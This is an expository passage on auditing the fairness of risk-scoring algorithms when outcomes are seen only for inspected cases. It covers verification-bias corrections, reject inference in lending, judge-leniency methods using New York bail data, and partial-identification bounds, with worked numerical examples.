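The corrections work well on average but can be unreliable in a single study, since one missed case may stand for many uninspected ones. In the biopsy example, each of the five cancers found after a normal scan represents ten patients. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the TPR for smaller numbers of cancers among the same 40 biopsies:

| Cancers found after a normal scan | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
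|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected TPR | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

Chance could easily produce such differences. The 95% confidence interval for five cancers in 40 biopsies runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a TPR between about 40% and 80%. If a hospital screened two groups of 500 patients in this way and found four such cancers in one group and two in the other, the corrected TPRs would be 63% and 77%, and a fairness audit would report a 14-point gap from a difference of two patients.

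Corrected estimates can vary widely even in a large screening study. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients taking a test with a true AUC of 0.750. From the same set of patients, they made five selections of about 10% for verification, favouring those with high test results. Each selection included between 40 and 65 patients with below-median results, of whom between zero and four had the disease. The corrected AUCs were 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790, so the test appeared almost useless in one repetition and good in another. They estimated that a study of this kind with 5,000 patients is about as precise as a study of 100 patients in which everyone is verified.

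Over 2,000 repetitions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC only 77% of the time. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing records to see how much the estimate varies. If the records contain no missed cases, none of the new samples will either, so the estimated TPR will be 100% every time.

Verifying more patients helped only when it uncovered more missed cases. The intervals contained the true AUC 67% of the time when 60% of patients were verified but almost none of those with low results, and 93% of the time when only 10% were verified but spread more evenly. The correction was fairly stable in a published heart study with 32 missed cases. Cronin and Vickers estimate that finding 25 missed cases instead would have raised the corrected TPR from 65% to only 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it to only 62%.

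In many studies, few of the people with negative results are examined. The tutorial by Arifin and Yusof uses heart scans from 2,688 patients, of whom 471 had the definitive examination. The uncorrected sensitivity is 97.5% and the uncorrected specificity is 14.4%. Only 44 of the examined patients had a negative scan, and five of them had heart disease, so any corrected sensitivity depends heavily on those five people.

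A different choice of estimator is unlikely to solve this. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) compared two new methods with several existing ones on simulated patients. The existing methods included Begg and Greenes's correction, inverse weighting and multiple imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes many times with random draws from an outcome model and averages the results. All the methods performed similarly. However, the simulated doctors verified 40% of patients with negative results, far more than is usual in screening. Arifin and Yusof also discarded any dataset with an empty cell in its two-by-two table of test results and disease, which excluded studies with no missed cases, where the problem is most serious.

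### Filling in outcomes for refused loan applicants

The reject inference methods used in credit scoring are versions of the same estimators. Reweighting approved applicants is inverse probability weighting, and extrapolating from them to refused applicants is outcome modelling. Coston and colleagues (2021) distinguish two forms of extrapolation. The first keeps the recorded outcomes of funded loans and uses predicted risks only for unfunded applications. The second uses predicted risks for all applications, including the funded ones.

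They tried both on 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, made between July 2017 and July 2019 by people who were not already customers. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and about 67 of the funded loans (2.0%) defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions with everyone else. Applicants from those regions made up 21.7% of all applicants and 19.7% of those funded.

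Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers built a semi-synthetic version of the data. They used a fifth of the applications to estimate how the chances of funding and default depended on an applicant's features. They used these chances to simulate a funding decision and an outcome for each applicant, hid the outcomes of those without funding, and trained several models. Since they knew every simulated outcome, they could compare each model's results among funded applicants with its results among all applicants.

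For every method the researchers tried, the difference between disadvantaged and other applicants looked smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. Models trained only on funded loans and models trained by reweighting also appeared more accurate than they were. Extrapolation produced smaller disparities than reweighting at similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that training with reweighting probably settled on a poor solution, so this result doesn't show that weighting is a worse way to estimate error rates.

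The experiment has two limits as evidence about fairness audits. First, it measured only the gap in average predicted risk. A lender can calculate that gap for all its applicants without knowing any outcomes, so it could avoid the error by including the people it refused. Calculating gaps in TPR and FPR requires outcomes, and the experiment did not measure the error in those gaps. Second, the artificial outcomes were missing at random by design. In the real data, an application counted as funded only if the bank approved it and the customer accepted the terms. Customers who accept an expensive loan may know something about their finances that the bank does not, in which case outcomes would not be missing at random.

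Valdrighi and colleagues worked out what happens to a fairness measure when the predictions for refused applicants are wrong. They code Y = 1 as able to repay. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and let ε be the average amount by which the model overstates the chance of repayment among those rejected. If the lender compares the share of each group that is able to repay, then

measured gap = true gap + r(a)ε(a) − r(b)ε(b).

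The predictions replace only the missing outcomes, so a group's prediction error ε matters in proportion to r, the share of its members whom the lender rejects. For equal opportunity, the measured share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts is the true share times 1 − rε/q, where q is the share of the group that counts as creditworthy once the predictions are filled in.

A model that is equally wrong about both groups can therefore still create a gap. In this example, the lender refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in each group (an FPR of 20% when Y = 1 means default), and the model overstates the chance of repayment among refused applicants by ten points in each:

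| Per 100 applicants | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 30 |
| Creditworthy | 50 | 80 |
| Creditworthy and refused | 10 | 16 |
| True FPR | 20% | 20% |
| Creditworthy and refused, according to the model | 15 | 19 |
| Measured FPR | 15/55 = 27% | 19/83 = 23% |

An algorithm trained to minimise the measured gap may also exploit these errors, reducing the measured gap without changing the true one. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the true gap in the share able to repay is at most five points if the measured gap and the imputation term, r(a)ε(a) − r(b)ε(b), are each at most 2.5 points. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter. The lender cannot observe ε but can estimate it by weighting the model's errors on people the lender previously accepted. The more the accepted and rejected applicants differ, the less certain that estimate becomes.

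They used this result to design a learning algorithm that fills in missing outcomes and also avoids separating accepted from rejected applicants too sharply. They tested it in three simulations based on real data, each with a target gap of at most five points. In the lending simulation, which measured equal opportunity, the new algorithm's true gap averaged three points. An algorithm that had access to everyone's true outcome had a gap of five points. Four algorithms without the correction, three of them designed to satisfy fairness or other constraints, had gaps of 30 to 41 points. However, the lender's total reward was 23% lower with the new algorithm than with one that did not account for fairness. In a simulation of school admissions, which measured the share of each group able to pass an exam, no algorithm met the target. The new algorithm and the one with full information both had gaps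 of 12 points.

These results apply to lenders that can change whom they accept while the algorithm learns. An auditor with a file of past decisions can use the formulas to see how much prediction errors would matter, but cannot go back and approve more risky applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues leave a version for historical records to future work.

### When nobody inspects the unflagged cases

Every estimator in this section fails if the audited algorithm alone decides whom to inspect and uses a fixed threshold. All flagged cases are then inspected and no others are (D = Ŷ), so the inspection probability e(X) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Inverse weighting gives every inspected case a weight of 1, and the estimated TPR is 100% because no inspected case represents the unflagged ones. The doubly robust score of each unflagged case is its predicted risk, with no observed errors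 to correct it.

Outcome modelling still produces an estimate, but only by extending a pattern found above the threshold to cases below it. Suppose the tax agency audits all 1,500 flagged returns and no others, and finds 600 that understate tax. If a model fitted to those audits predicts an average risk of 2% among the 8,500 unflagged returns, the estimated TPR is 78%. If it predicts 5%, the estimate is 59%, and at 8% it is 47%. Several models might fit the audited returns equally well and still give predictions this different, and the agency has no audits of unflagged returns to test them against.

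The rates are easier to correct if the audited algorithm is new and the old inspections followed other rules, since some of the cases it leaves unflagged will probably have been inspected. A change of threshold can help in the same way. Valdrighi and colleagues count an applicant as covered if any earlier version of the lending policy might have accepted someone similar, so older, more generous policies provide evidence about people the current one always refuses. This works only if the relationship between features and repayment has not changed since.

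Overlap can also exist but rest on too few cases to be useful. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a prostate-cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Doctors advised a biopsy for anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, one had a biopsy, after a computer program spotted a suspicious area on his scan. The Begg and Greenes correction applies his result to the other 220, so either all of them are counted as having significant cancer or none are. The estimated sensitivity of the tests changed little after the correction, which suggests that his biopsy found no significant cancer. One biopsy is still very weak evidence about 220 other men, especially as doctors chose him because of the suspicious area. Day and colleagues pass on the advice to biopsy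 a random sample of people with negative results, which would create overlap by design.

When overlap is lacking, Coston, Mishler and colleagues suggest removing cases for which the decision was nearly certain. The remaining cases satisfy the overlap assumption, but the error rates apply only to them. If the tax agency never audits wage earners whom its algorithm leaves unflagged, removing those returns also removes any understatements among them, so the measured TPR will be higher than the TPR for the whole population.

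In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to trust experts where they all agree. They argued that decision-makers often leave a certain kind of case uninspected because it is easy to judge, as when doctors do not test plainly healthy patients. Their method estimates each case's chance of inspection and, if that chance is below 5%, records the experts' judgment as the true outcome, which is Y = 0 for an uninspected case. The remaining cases have enough overlap for inverse weighting.

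The researchers tested the method on records from the Allegheny County child-maltreatment hotline, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. In the real data, the method made little difference to measured accuracy because staff were confident about screening out only a few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that staff screened out many more calls, all of them correctly. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the calls that staff had confidently dismissed, and the new method corrected this. But the test could not show whether experts who agree are usually right, because the researchers had altered the data to make them right.

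Usually only one expert judges each case, so agreement between experts can't be observed directly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction. When the model is confident and its confidence comes from many experts, not just one or two, they infer that experts would agree about the case. They warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, which the data alone cannot rule out. As a partial check, they suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups.

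This approach was designed for training models, and it can be circular in an audit. If the algorithm's threshold determined who was inspected, the agreement in the records only reflects the algorithm's own output. Recording every unflagged tax return as correct would then give the agency a TPR of 100%. Even where people made the decisions independently, the method may conceal the disparity that the audit is meant to detect. As in the disparate censorship that Chang and Wiens describe, untested people count as healthy, even if doctors test some groups less readily than others. If doctors almost never test women with certain symptoms, an auditor who treats their agreement as the truth will record all those women as healthy, and will not count it as an error when the algorithm fails to flag the ones who are ill.

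## What can differences between lenient and strict decision-makers reveal?

The corrections described so far, including doubly robust estimation, assume that the records explain who was inspected. That assumption is doubtful for bail hearings. In New York City, a judge sees the defendant for a few minutes and has the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation from a six-item checklist. An auditor can obtain most of the paperwork but not the judge's impression of the defendant. If judges use their impressions well, the defendants they release are less dangerous than the ones they detain with identical records. Giving the released defendants more weight cannot correct for this difference.

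Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 60%, the lenient judge's records contain outcomes for many people whom the strict judge would have detained. An auditor can use this difference without knowing either judge's reasoning.

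In this section, Y = 1 means that a defendant would commit misconduct if released, by failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Ŷ = 1 means that the algorithm recommends detention.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which tests an algorithm on the cases of the most lenient decision-makers. Take two invented judges who each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 commit misconduct. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 190 do. To compare the algorithm with the strict judge, an auditor takes these steps:

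1. Set aside the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained.
2. Rank the 900 released people by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Detain the riskiest 200 on paper, which leaves 700 released, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count the misconduct among those 700 and divide by all 1,000 cases. If 110 of the 200 people removed had committed misconduct, 160 cases remain, and the failure rate is 16%.

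The strict judge's failure rate is 19%, so the algorithm would have prevented 30 more cases of misconduct while detaining the same number of people. Contraction only removes people from the released group, and the court knows the outcome for everyone in that group, so the auditor never has to guess what a detained person would have done.

The method can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%. It also tests the algorithm only in combination with that judge. An algorithm working alone might have released some of the 100 people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The 16% is the algorithm's own failure rate only if it would have detained all 100 as well. The estimate also uses only the cases of one judge or a few similar ones, so it can be imprecise even when the court has records of many cases.

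Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the idea to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used an algorithm to choose which of them to detain, and compared its choices with those of stricter judges. Their simulations indicated that a rule based on predicted risk could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These results concern the amount of crime and the make-up of the jail population, and do not establish whether the algorithm makes mistakes equally often for Black and white defendants.

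### Why a failure rate is not an error rate

Contraction estimates the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct, P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1). Detained defendants cannot fail to appear, so this share does not depend on how they would have behaved if released, although the true and false positive rates do.

In the example, the algorithm and the lenient judge together detain 300 people. Let u be the number of the judge's 100 detainees who would have committed misconduct. The TPR is then (110 + u)/(270 + u), which is 41% if u is 0 and 57% if u is 100. The FPR is (190 − u)/(730 − u), which falls from 26% to 14% over the same range. The failure rate is 16% for every value of u.

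The two kinds of rate are related by

failure rate = (1 − TPR) × P(Y = 1).

To find a group's TPR, an auditor who knows its failure rate therefore also needs the share of the whole group that would commit misconduct. Contraction does not provide that share, because even the lenient judge detained 100 people, and we don't know what they would have done if released.

### Reducing the problem to four numbers

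*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) shows how to estimate both quantities. For each race, let p be the misconduct risk, P(Y = 1), and f the failure rate, P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1). The paper writes these as μ and ρ. It codes a recommendation to release as 1, so its ρ, the average product of that recommendation and the true outcome, equals f. With two races, there are four unknowns.

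The false negative rate, the share of people with Y = 1 whom the algorithm would release, is f/p, and the TPR is 1 − f/p. The FPR also requires s, the share of the group that the algorithm recommends for release:

FPR = 1 − (s − f)/(1 − p).

An auditor can calculate s directly by running the algorithm on everyone's file. The auditor doesn't have to fill in anyone's individual outcome, because the formulas use only averages.

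Estimating p and f would be easy if one judge released everybody. Because of random assignment, that judge's defendants would be typical of all defendants of their race, and all their outcomes would be known. No judge releases everybody, so the researchers extrapolate from the judges they have. For each judge and race, they calculate the release rate, the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, and the share who committed misconduct and had been recommended for release. They then fit a line or curve relating each share to the release rate and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

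An invented court with three judges, who have equal caseloads from one group, shows the arithmetic:

| Judge's release rate | Misconduct among released | Misconduct and algorithm recommends release, among released |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 20% |
| 80% | 30% | 21% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |
| 100% (projected) | 36% | 23% |

Misconduct rises with leniency because more lenient judges release riskier people. The false negative rate is 23/36, or 64%, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 36%. An auditor who pooled the released defendants would get a TPR of about 30%. This underestimate is expected when outcomes are observed only for people the judges trust enough to release, because the judges tend to detain the same people the algorithm would.

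This approach allows for the possibility that judges act on information missing from the data. It also uses every judge's records, whereas contraction discards most of them.

### The New York estimates

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City bail judges between November 2008 and November 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They then set its threshold so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share the judges released.

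The first two rows of this table contain their four estimates. The other rows follow from the formulas above, with s calculated from the overall release rate, the 10.4-point gap in recommended release rates and the racial make-up of the sample.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct risk (p) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Failure rate (f) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| False negative rate (f/p) | 65% | 49% |
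| TPR (1 − f/p) | 35% | 51% |
| Recommended for release (s) | 78% | 68% |
| FPR | 15% | 17% |

Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants but only 49% of Black defendants. An auditor who compared only failure rates would have found almost no disparity, because those rates differ by barely a percentage point. The failure rates are similar despite the gap in release rates because the estimated misconduct risk is higher among Black defendants.

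The researchers summarise both kinds of error in one figure. They average the racial gap in recommended release among people who would commit misconduct with the gap among people who would not, weighting each by that type's share of all defendants. By this measure, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same true outcome. About 39% of defendants would commit misconduct, so the rounded figures in the table give 0.39 × 16.5 + 0.61 × 2.5, or 8.0 points.

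About four-fifths of the total therefore comes from greater leniency towards white defendants who would commit misconduct. The difference in false positive rates, which concern defendants who would not commit misconduct, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers note that a test of equal opportunity, which compares only false positive rates in this setting, might have missed the disparity. Someone who thinks a fairness audit should mainly protect defendants who pose no risk may find the 7.9 points less troubling.

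"Discrimination" here also has a broad meaning, covering any difference in treatment between people with the same true outcome, even one that arises because an accurate model relies on features that differ between the groups. A simpler model, resembling the checklists many courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points.

The human judges had a smaller gap. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the same cases and definition, and estimated that judges' release rate was 4.2 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. An algorithm that detained as many people as the judges would have nearly doubled the disparity. This is consistent with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which found that a predictive model can reduce racial disparities but did not find that every model does.

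### How much did selection matter in New York?

Arnold and colleagues also estimated the gap from released defendants alone and got 6.7 points instead of 7.9. The 1.2-point difference was on the edge of statistical significance. An audit of inspected cases alone would therefore have found the disparity but understated it by about 15%. The researchers conclude that there is little scope for selection bias in this setting.

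This is the most direct evidence available on how far the problem distorts a real fairness comparison, and it is reassuring. Misconduct rates among released defendants were 26.6% for white defendants and 33.2% for Black defendants. The estimated rates for all defendants are 8 and 10 points higher, respectively. Together with the release rates of 76.7% and 69.5%, these estimates imply that about 61% of detained white defendants and 67% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct. Judges were plainly selective about whom they released, but their choices distorted the figures for both races in similar ways, so most of the error cancelled out in the comparison.

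New York's judges also released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so only a minority of outcomes were missing. A small bias where most outcomes are known does not mean the bias would be small for an agency such as the IRS, which knows hardly any outcomes.

### Removing the disparity from the algorithm

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull went on from measuring the disparity to designing algorithms without it. They worked with linear risk scores, which add up a defendant's recorded features after multiplying each by a fixed weight. In such a score, the racial gap among people with the same true outcome is

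gap = Σ Γβ,

where the sum is over features, β is a feature's weight, and Γ is the racial difference in that feature among people with the same outcome. Suppose that Black defendants are ten points more likely than white defendants with the same misconduct potential to have an earlier felony conviction, perhaps because of past policing. If the score adds eight points of risk for such a conviction, this feature contributes 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points to the gap.

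The remedy is to subtract Γ from the feature for Black defendants before fitting the score. Every adjusted feature then has the same average for both races among people with the same outcome, and so does any linear score built from them. Calculating Γ requires knowing how each feature relates to the true outcome among all defendants, including detained ones. The researchers estimate this relation by projecting averages across judges to a release rate of 100%, as before.

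The working-paper version, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), reports results for a score with 12 features, again from New York. A conventional score trained on released defendants rated Black defendants 2.5 points riskier than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new score had no such gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. The researchers describe this as a rare free lunch, but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selection, which by itself reduced the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly.

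They also built their fairer scores from released defendants only, without correcting for selection, and found small and statistically insignificant gaps. Little of Kallus and Zhou's residual unfairness appeared in New York's bail courts with these linear scores. However, the method adjusts people's features according to their race, and the researchers acknowledge that US courts might treat this as unlawful disparate treatment.

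### Are cases assigned at random?

The New York results depend on judges receiving comparable defendants. The city's courts use a rotating calendar to assign judges to day and night shifts, and most defendants appear shortly after arrest, so lawyers and police have little chance to choose a judge. But judges can ask for particular shifts, and the defendants on a Friday night in Brooklyn may differ from those on a weekday morning in Manhattan. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year.

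If judges were assigned at random, defendants' recorded characteristics should not predict the leniency of their judge. Tests of this gave p-values of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants, which is consistent with random assignment, though the second is not far from the usual threshold for concern. The test covers only recorded characteristics, but an auditor cannot check the missing-at-random assumption even to this extent.

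Adjusting for courtroom and time also requires assuming that these circumstances change all judges' behaviour by about the same amount. When the researchers let each judge's tendencies vary over time, their estimates of the judges' own racial disparity stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

The comparison is also valid only if judges affect misconduct solely through their release decisions. Bail terms could violate this condition, because having to pay a high bail might change how a defendant behaves after release. About 14% of released defendants had paid money bail. Arnold and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no separate effect of the bail amount, and they obtained similar results for the judges when they counted only unconditional release as release.

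### How far can the line be extended?

No judge in New York released everyone. Several released 85% or more on average, so the projection to a 100% release rate covers the last 10 to 15 percentage points without data. The projection matters most in that range because the people whom even lenient judges detain are likely to be the riskiest.

Outcomes are rarely observed for defendants whom nearly every judge detains, which is the lack of overlap that De-Arteaga and colleagues warned about. In New York, judges almost always deny bail in cases of murder, kidnapping, arson and serious drug dealing. These cases make up only about 0.8% of the sample, so whatever those defendants would have done if released, they could change the estimate of overall misconduct risk by less than one percentage point. The problem would be serious in a court where such cases made up a tenth of the total.

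The researchers tested the projection on a quantity they already knew. They predicted each defendant's misconduct from recorded features, hid the predictions for detained people, and projected across judges to estimate the average for all defendants. The confidence interval contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is encouraging, but the predictions use only recorded information, so the test would not detect whether judges' private impressions bend the curve near a 100% release rate.

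The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line, a quadratic curve and the flexible "local linear" curve behind the main results fit the observed judges about equally well, but their estimates of Black defendants' misconduct risk at 100% range from 39.4% to 43.6%. An auditor who does not extend a curve to 100% can still find a range for each number, which is a form of partial identification.

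### When judges differ in skill

Contraction and projection are easiest to justify if all judges rank defendants by risk in the same order and differ only in how much risk they accept. A lenient judge would then release everyone a strict judge releases, plus some riskier people. Economists call this monotonicity. Real judges disagree about who is risky, and some predict risk better than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did at least as well.

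In New York, judges with similar release rates had noticeably different rates of misconduct among the people they released. If the judges had the same skill and ranked defendants the same way, the results for each race would lie on a single curve, apart from chance. Formal tests also reject monotonicity for both races.

Projection can survive this, as a simple model in the 2022 paper shows. Let π be a judge's release rate and λ the judge's skill, measured as the difference in true risk between the defendants whom the judge considers most and least risky. If risk rises steadily along the judge's ranking, then

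misconduct among released = p − λ(1 − π)/2.

At π = 1 the second term vanishes, because skill cannot matter to a judge who releases everyone. The difficulty is in getting there from the judges who exist. Take a group with a true risk of 40%:

| Release rate | Misconduct among released, all judges equally skilled (λ = 60 points) | Misconduct among released, lenient judges more skilled (λ = 40, 60 and 80 points) |
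|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31% | 34% |
| 80% | 34% | 34% |
| 90% | 37% | 36% |
| Straight line extended to 100% | 40% | 37% |
| Quadratic curve extended to 100% | 40% | 40% |

Differences in skill that are unrelated to leniency only scatter the points around the right line. When skill rises with leniency, a straight line gives the wrong answer, but a quadratic curve is still correct in this model. A more complicated relationship would need a more flexible curve, which would give less precise estimates. If skill and leniency were related in only one racial group, the resulting error would look like a difference between the groups.

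In 2022, Arnold and colleagues addressed the problem with a second method, a full model of how judges estimate risk and act on those estimates. The model allows skill to vary between judges and races but requires assumptions about the statistical form of that variation. It estimates misconduct risk at 39.1% for white defendants and 44.1% for Black defendants, which roughly halves the difference between the races.

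The next table applies each published estimate of p to the algorithm's false negative rate, holding the failure rates at 22.6% and 21.3%. A different curve would also change the failure rates, so the results indicate how sensitive the gap is to p and are not new estimates.

| Method for estimating p | p, white | p, Black | False negative rate, white | False negative rate, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
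| Local linear curve | 34.6% | 43.6% | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 67% | 53% | 14 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 71% | 54% | 17 points |
| Model of judges' skill | 39.1% | 44.1% | 58% | 48% | 10 points |

In every row, the algorithm is more lenient towards white defendants who would commit misconduct, but the gap ranges from 10 to 17 points. That range is much wider than the 1.2 points by which the naive calculation understated the overall disparity. The two measures differ, since the 1.2 points refer to the weighted average of both kinds of error, but the comparison suggests that in New York the choice of correction may matter as much as the decision to correct.

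### Use outside the courts

Arnold and colleagues suggest the method for police officers, employers, benefits examiners, loan officers and doctors, when an institution assigns them cases almost at random and records the outcomes of the cases they select. For settings where nothing resembles random assignment, Khan, Tamer and Yao offer a model derived from Heckman's selection model in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2025). Their model requires the hidden factors to be independent of the recorded features.

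Random assignment is not enough, however, if every decision-maker inspects only a minority of their cases. Suppose that tax examiners receive returns at random, and that the strictest examiner audits 3% of them and the most lenient audits 1%. If 35% of the strictest examiner's audits and 40% of the most lenient examiner's audits find an understatement, a straight line through the two points falls by 2.5 percentage points for each additional percent of returns audited. Extended to 100%, the line would put the share of understated returns at minus 208%. A curve could avoid this impossible result, but its value at 100% would depend almost entirely on the shape the fairness auditor chose.

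## What can be concluded when inspectors knew things the auditor does not?

When inspectors acted on information missing from the records, an auditor often cannot calculate a single true positive rate, but can still work out which rates are possible. Economists and statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the auditor's assumptions narrow a quantity only to a range. The economist Charles Manski developed the approach for selectively observed outcomes from 1989 onwards. The worst-case gaps that Fawkes and colleagues calculated are an example, and researchers also use the approach for other fairness questions. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used it to bound counterfactual measures of fairness for the COMPAS risk score.

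### Bounds without assumptions

In the main tax example, the agency audits 1,200 of its 1,500 flagged returns and 425 of its 8,500 unflagged ones. That leaves 300 flagged and 8,075 unflagged returns without an audit. Let u be the number of the 300 that understate tax and v the number of the 8,075 that do. The audits found 480 understated returns among the flagged ones and 20 among the others, so

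TPR = (480 + u) / (500 + u + v).

The TPR is lowest, at 480/8,575 or 5.6%, if no unaudited flagged return understates tax and every unaudited unflagged return does (u = 0, v = 8,075). It is highest, at 780/800 or 97.5%, in the opposite case (u = 300, v = 0). The FPR is 71.6% in the first case and 7.8% in the second.

These are the assumption-free bounds, and every TPR between them fits the agency's records about equally well. The range includes both the true rate of 60% and the misleading inspected-case rate of 96%, so the bounds cannot rule out the inspected-case rate. Auditing every flagged return would barely narrow the range, which would still run from 6.9% to 96.8%.

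### Limiting how different the uninspected cases can be

The TPR can be as low as 5.6% only if all 8,075 unaudited, unflagged returns understate tax, which few people would believe when fewer than 5% of the audited ones did. An auditor might assume that understatements are between half and twice as common among unaudited returns as among audited returns with the same flag status. Of the audited returns, 40% of the flagged ones and 4.7% of the unflagged ones understated tax, so under this assumption u is between 60 and 240, and v is between 190 and 760. The TPR is then between 41% (540/1,320) and 77% (720/930).

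| How common understatements are among unaudited returns, compared with audited returns with the same flag | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Anything possible | 5.6–97.5% | 7.8–71.6% |
| Half to twice as common | 41–77% | 8.6–11.1% |
| Half as common to equally common | 57–74% | 9.8–10.6% |
| Equally common (missing at random) | 60% | 10% |

The auditor can estimate the FPR quite precisely once the extreme cases are ruled out. Most returns are correct, so doubling the share of understatements among unaudited returns barely changes the number of correct ones. The TPR stays uncertain because its denominator, the number of understated returns, could more than double.

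The third row of the table uses knowledge of the direction of selection. If the agency's staff choose suspicious returns, the returns they leave alone should be no worse than the ones they audit, which rules out values above "equally common". This halves the width of the range for the TPR.

A narrower range is useful only if its assumption is true. In the earlier example of skilled auditors, staff found understatements in 47.5% of the flagged returns they audited and 20% of the unflagged ones. Among the returns they did not audit, the true shares were 10% and 4%, about a fifth as high. A fairness auditor who assumed they were half to twice as high would calculate a TPR of 16–49%, which excludes the true rate of 60%.

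The agency found only 20 understated returns among its 425 audits of unflagged returns, so the 4.7% could easily have been 3% or 7%. Allowing for this sampling error alone would widen the 41–77% range to about 32–84%.

### The confounding function

The agency example has only one recorded feature, the flag. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, extended the method to any number of features. They define a confounding function, which is the difference in risk between uninspected and inspected cases with the same recorded features:

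δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

Write μ(x) for the risk among inspected cases with features x, and e(x) for their chance of inspection, as before. The risk among all cases with those features is then

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = μ(x) + (1 − e(x))δ(x).

The records supply μ(x) and e(x) but not δ(x), so the auditor has to choose a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both limits to zero gives the missing-at-random assumption. At the other extreme, the auditor assumes only that the risk among uninspected cases lies between 0 and 1, so δ(x) lies between −μ(x) and 1 − μ(x), which gives the assumption-free bounds. The range of possible risks for a given kind of case is then as wide as the share of such cases that nobody inspected, which is 95 percentage points for the agency's unflagged returns.

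Older methods of sensitivity analysis limit how strongly hidden information could have affected the decision to inspect. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the difference in outcomes, δ(x), because the private motives behind past decisions are hard to reason about, especially when both a bank and an applicant had to agree to a loan. They show that several older methods can be translated into limits on δ(x).

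### Where the limits can come from

The simplest limits are multiples of the observed rate, μ(x), such as "half to twice". The auditor chooses two numbers, Γ₁ and Γ₂, and assumes that the risk among uninspected cases lies between Γ₁μ(x) and Γ₂μ(x). Some lenders already do this informally when they scale up the default rate of approved applicants to estimate that of refused ones. The method needs overlap, meaning that some cases of each kind must have been inspected, because otherwise there is no observed rate to multiply. If the agency had audited only flagged returns, "half to twice" would place no limit on understatements among the others.

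Evidence from other settings can help an auditor choose the multiples. In New York's bail courts, the estimates by Arnold and colleagues imply that detained defendants, if released, would have committed misconduct 2.0 to 2.3 times as often as released defendants of the same race. Recorded features such as the charge explain part of that difference, so the multiple for defendants with identical recorded features was probably smaller.

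A proxy outcome can also limit the possible risk among uninspected cases, if institutions record it for everyone. For example, a refused mortgage applicant may default on a credit card, and a patient whom nobody tested may later fall seriously ill. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often for inspected and uninspected cases with the same features. Let γ be that rate and q the share of uninspected cases with a positive proxy. The risk among uninspected cases then lies between |1 − γ − q| and 1 − |γ − q|.

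Suppose that card default matches mortgage default for 95% of approved applicants, and that 10% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. If the match rate is the same for refused applicants, the proxy is wrong for 5% of them. If that 5% all defaulted on a card but would have repaid a mortgage, the true mortgage default rate among refused applicants is 5%. If they all kept up their card payments but would have defaulted on a mortgage, it is 15%.

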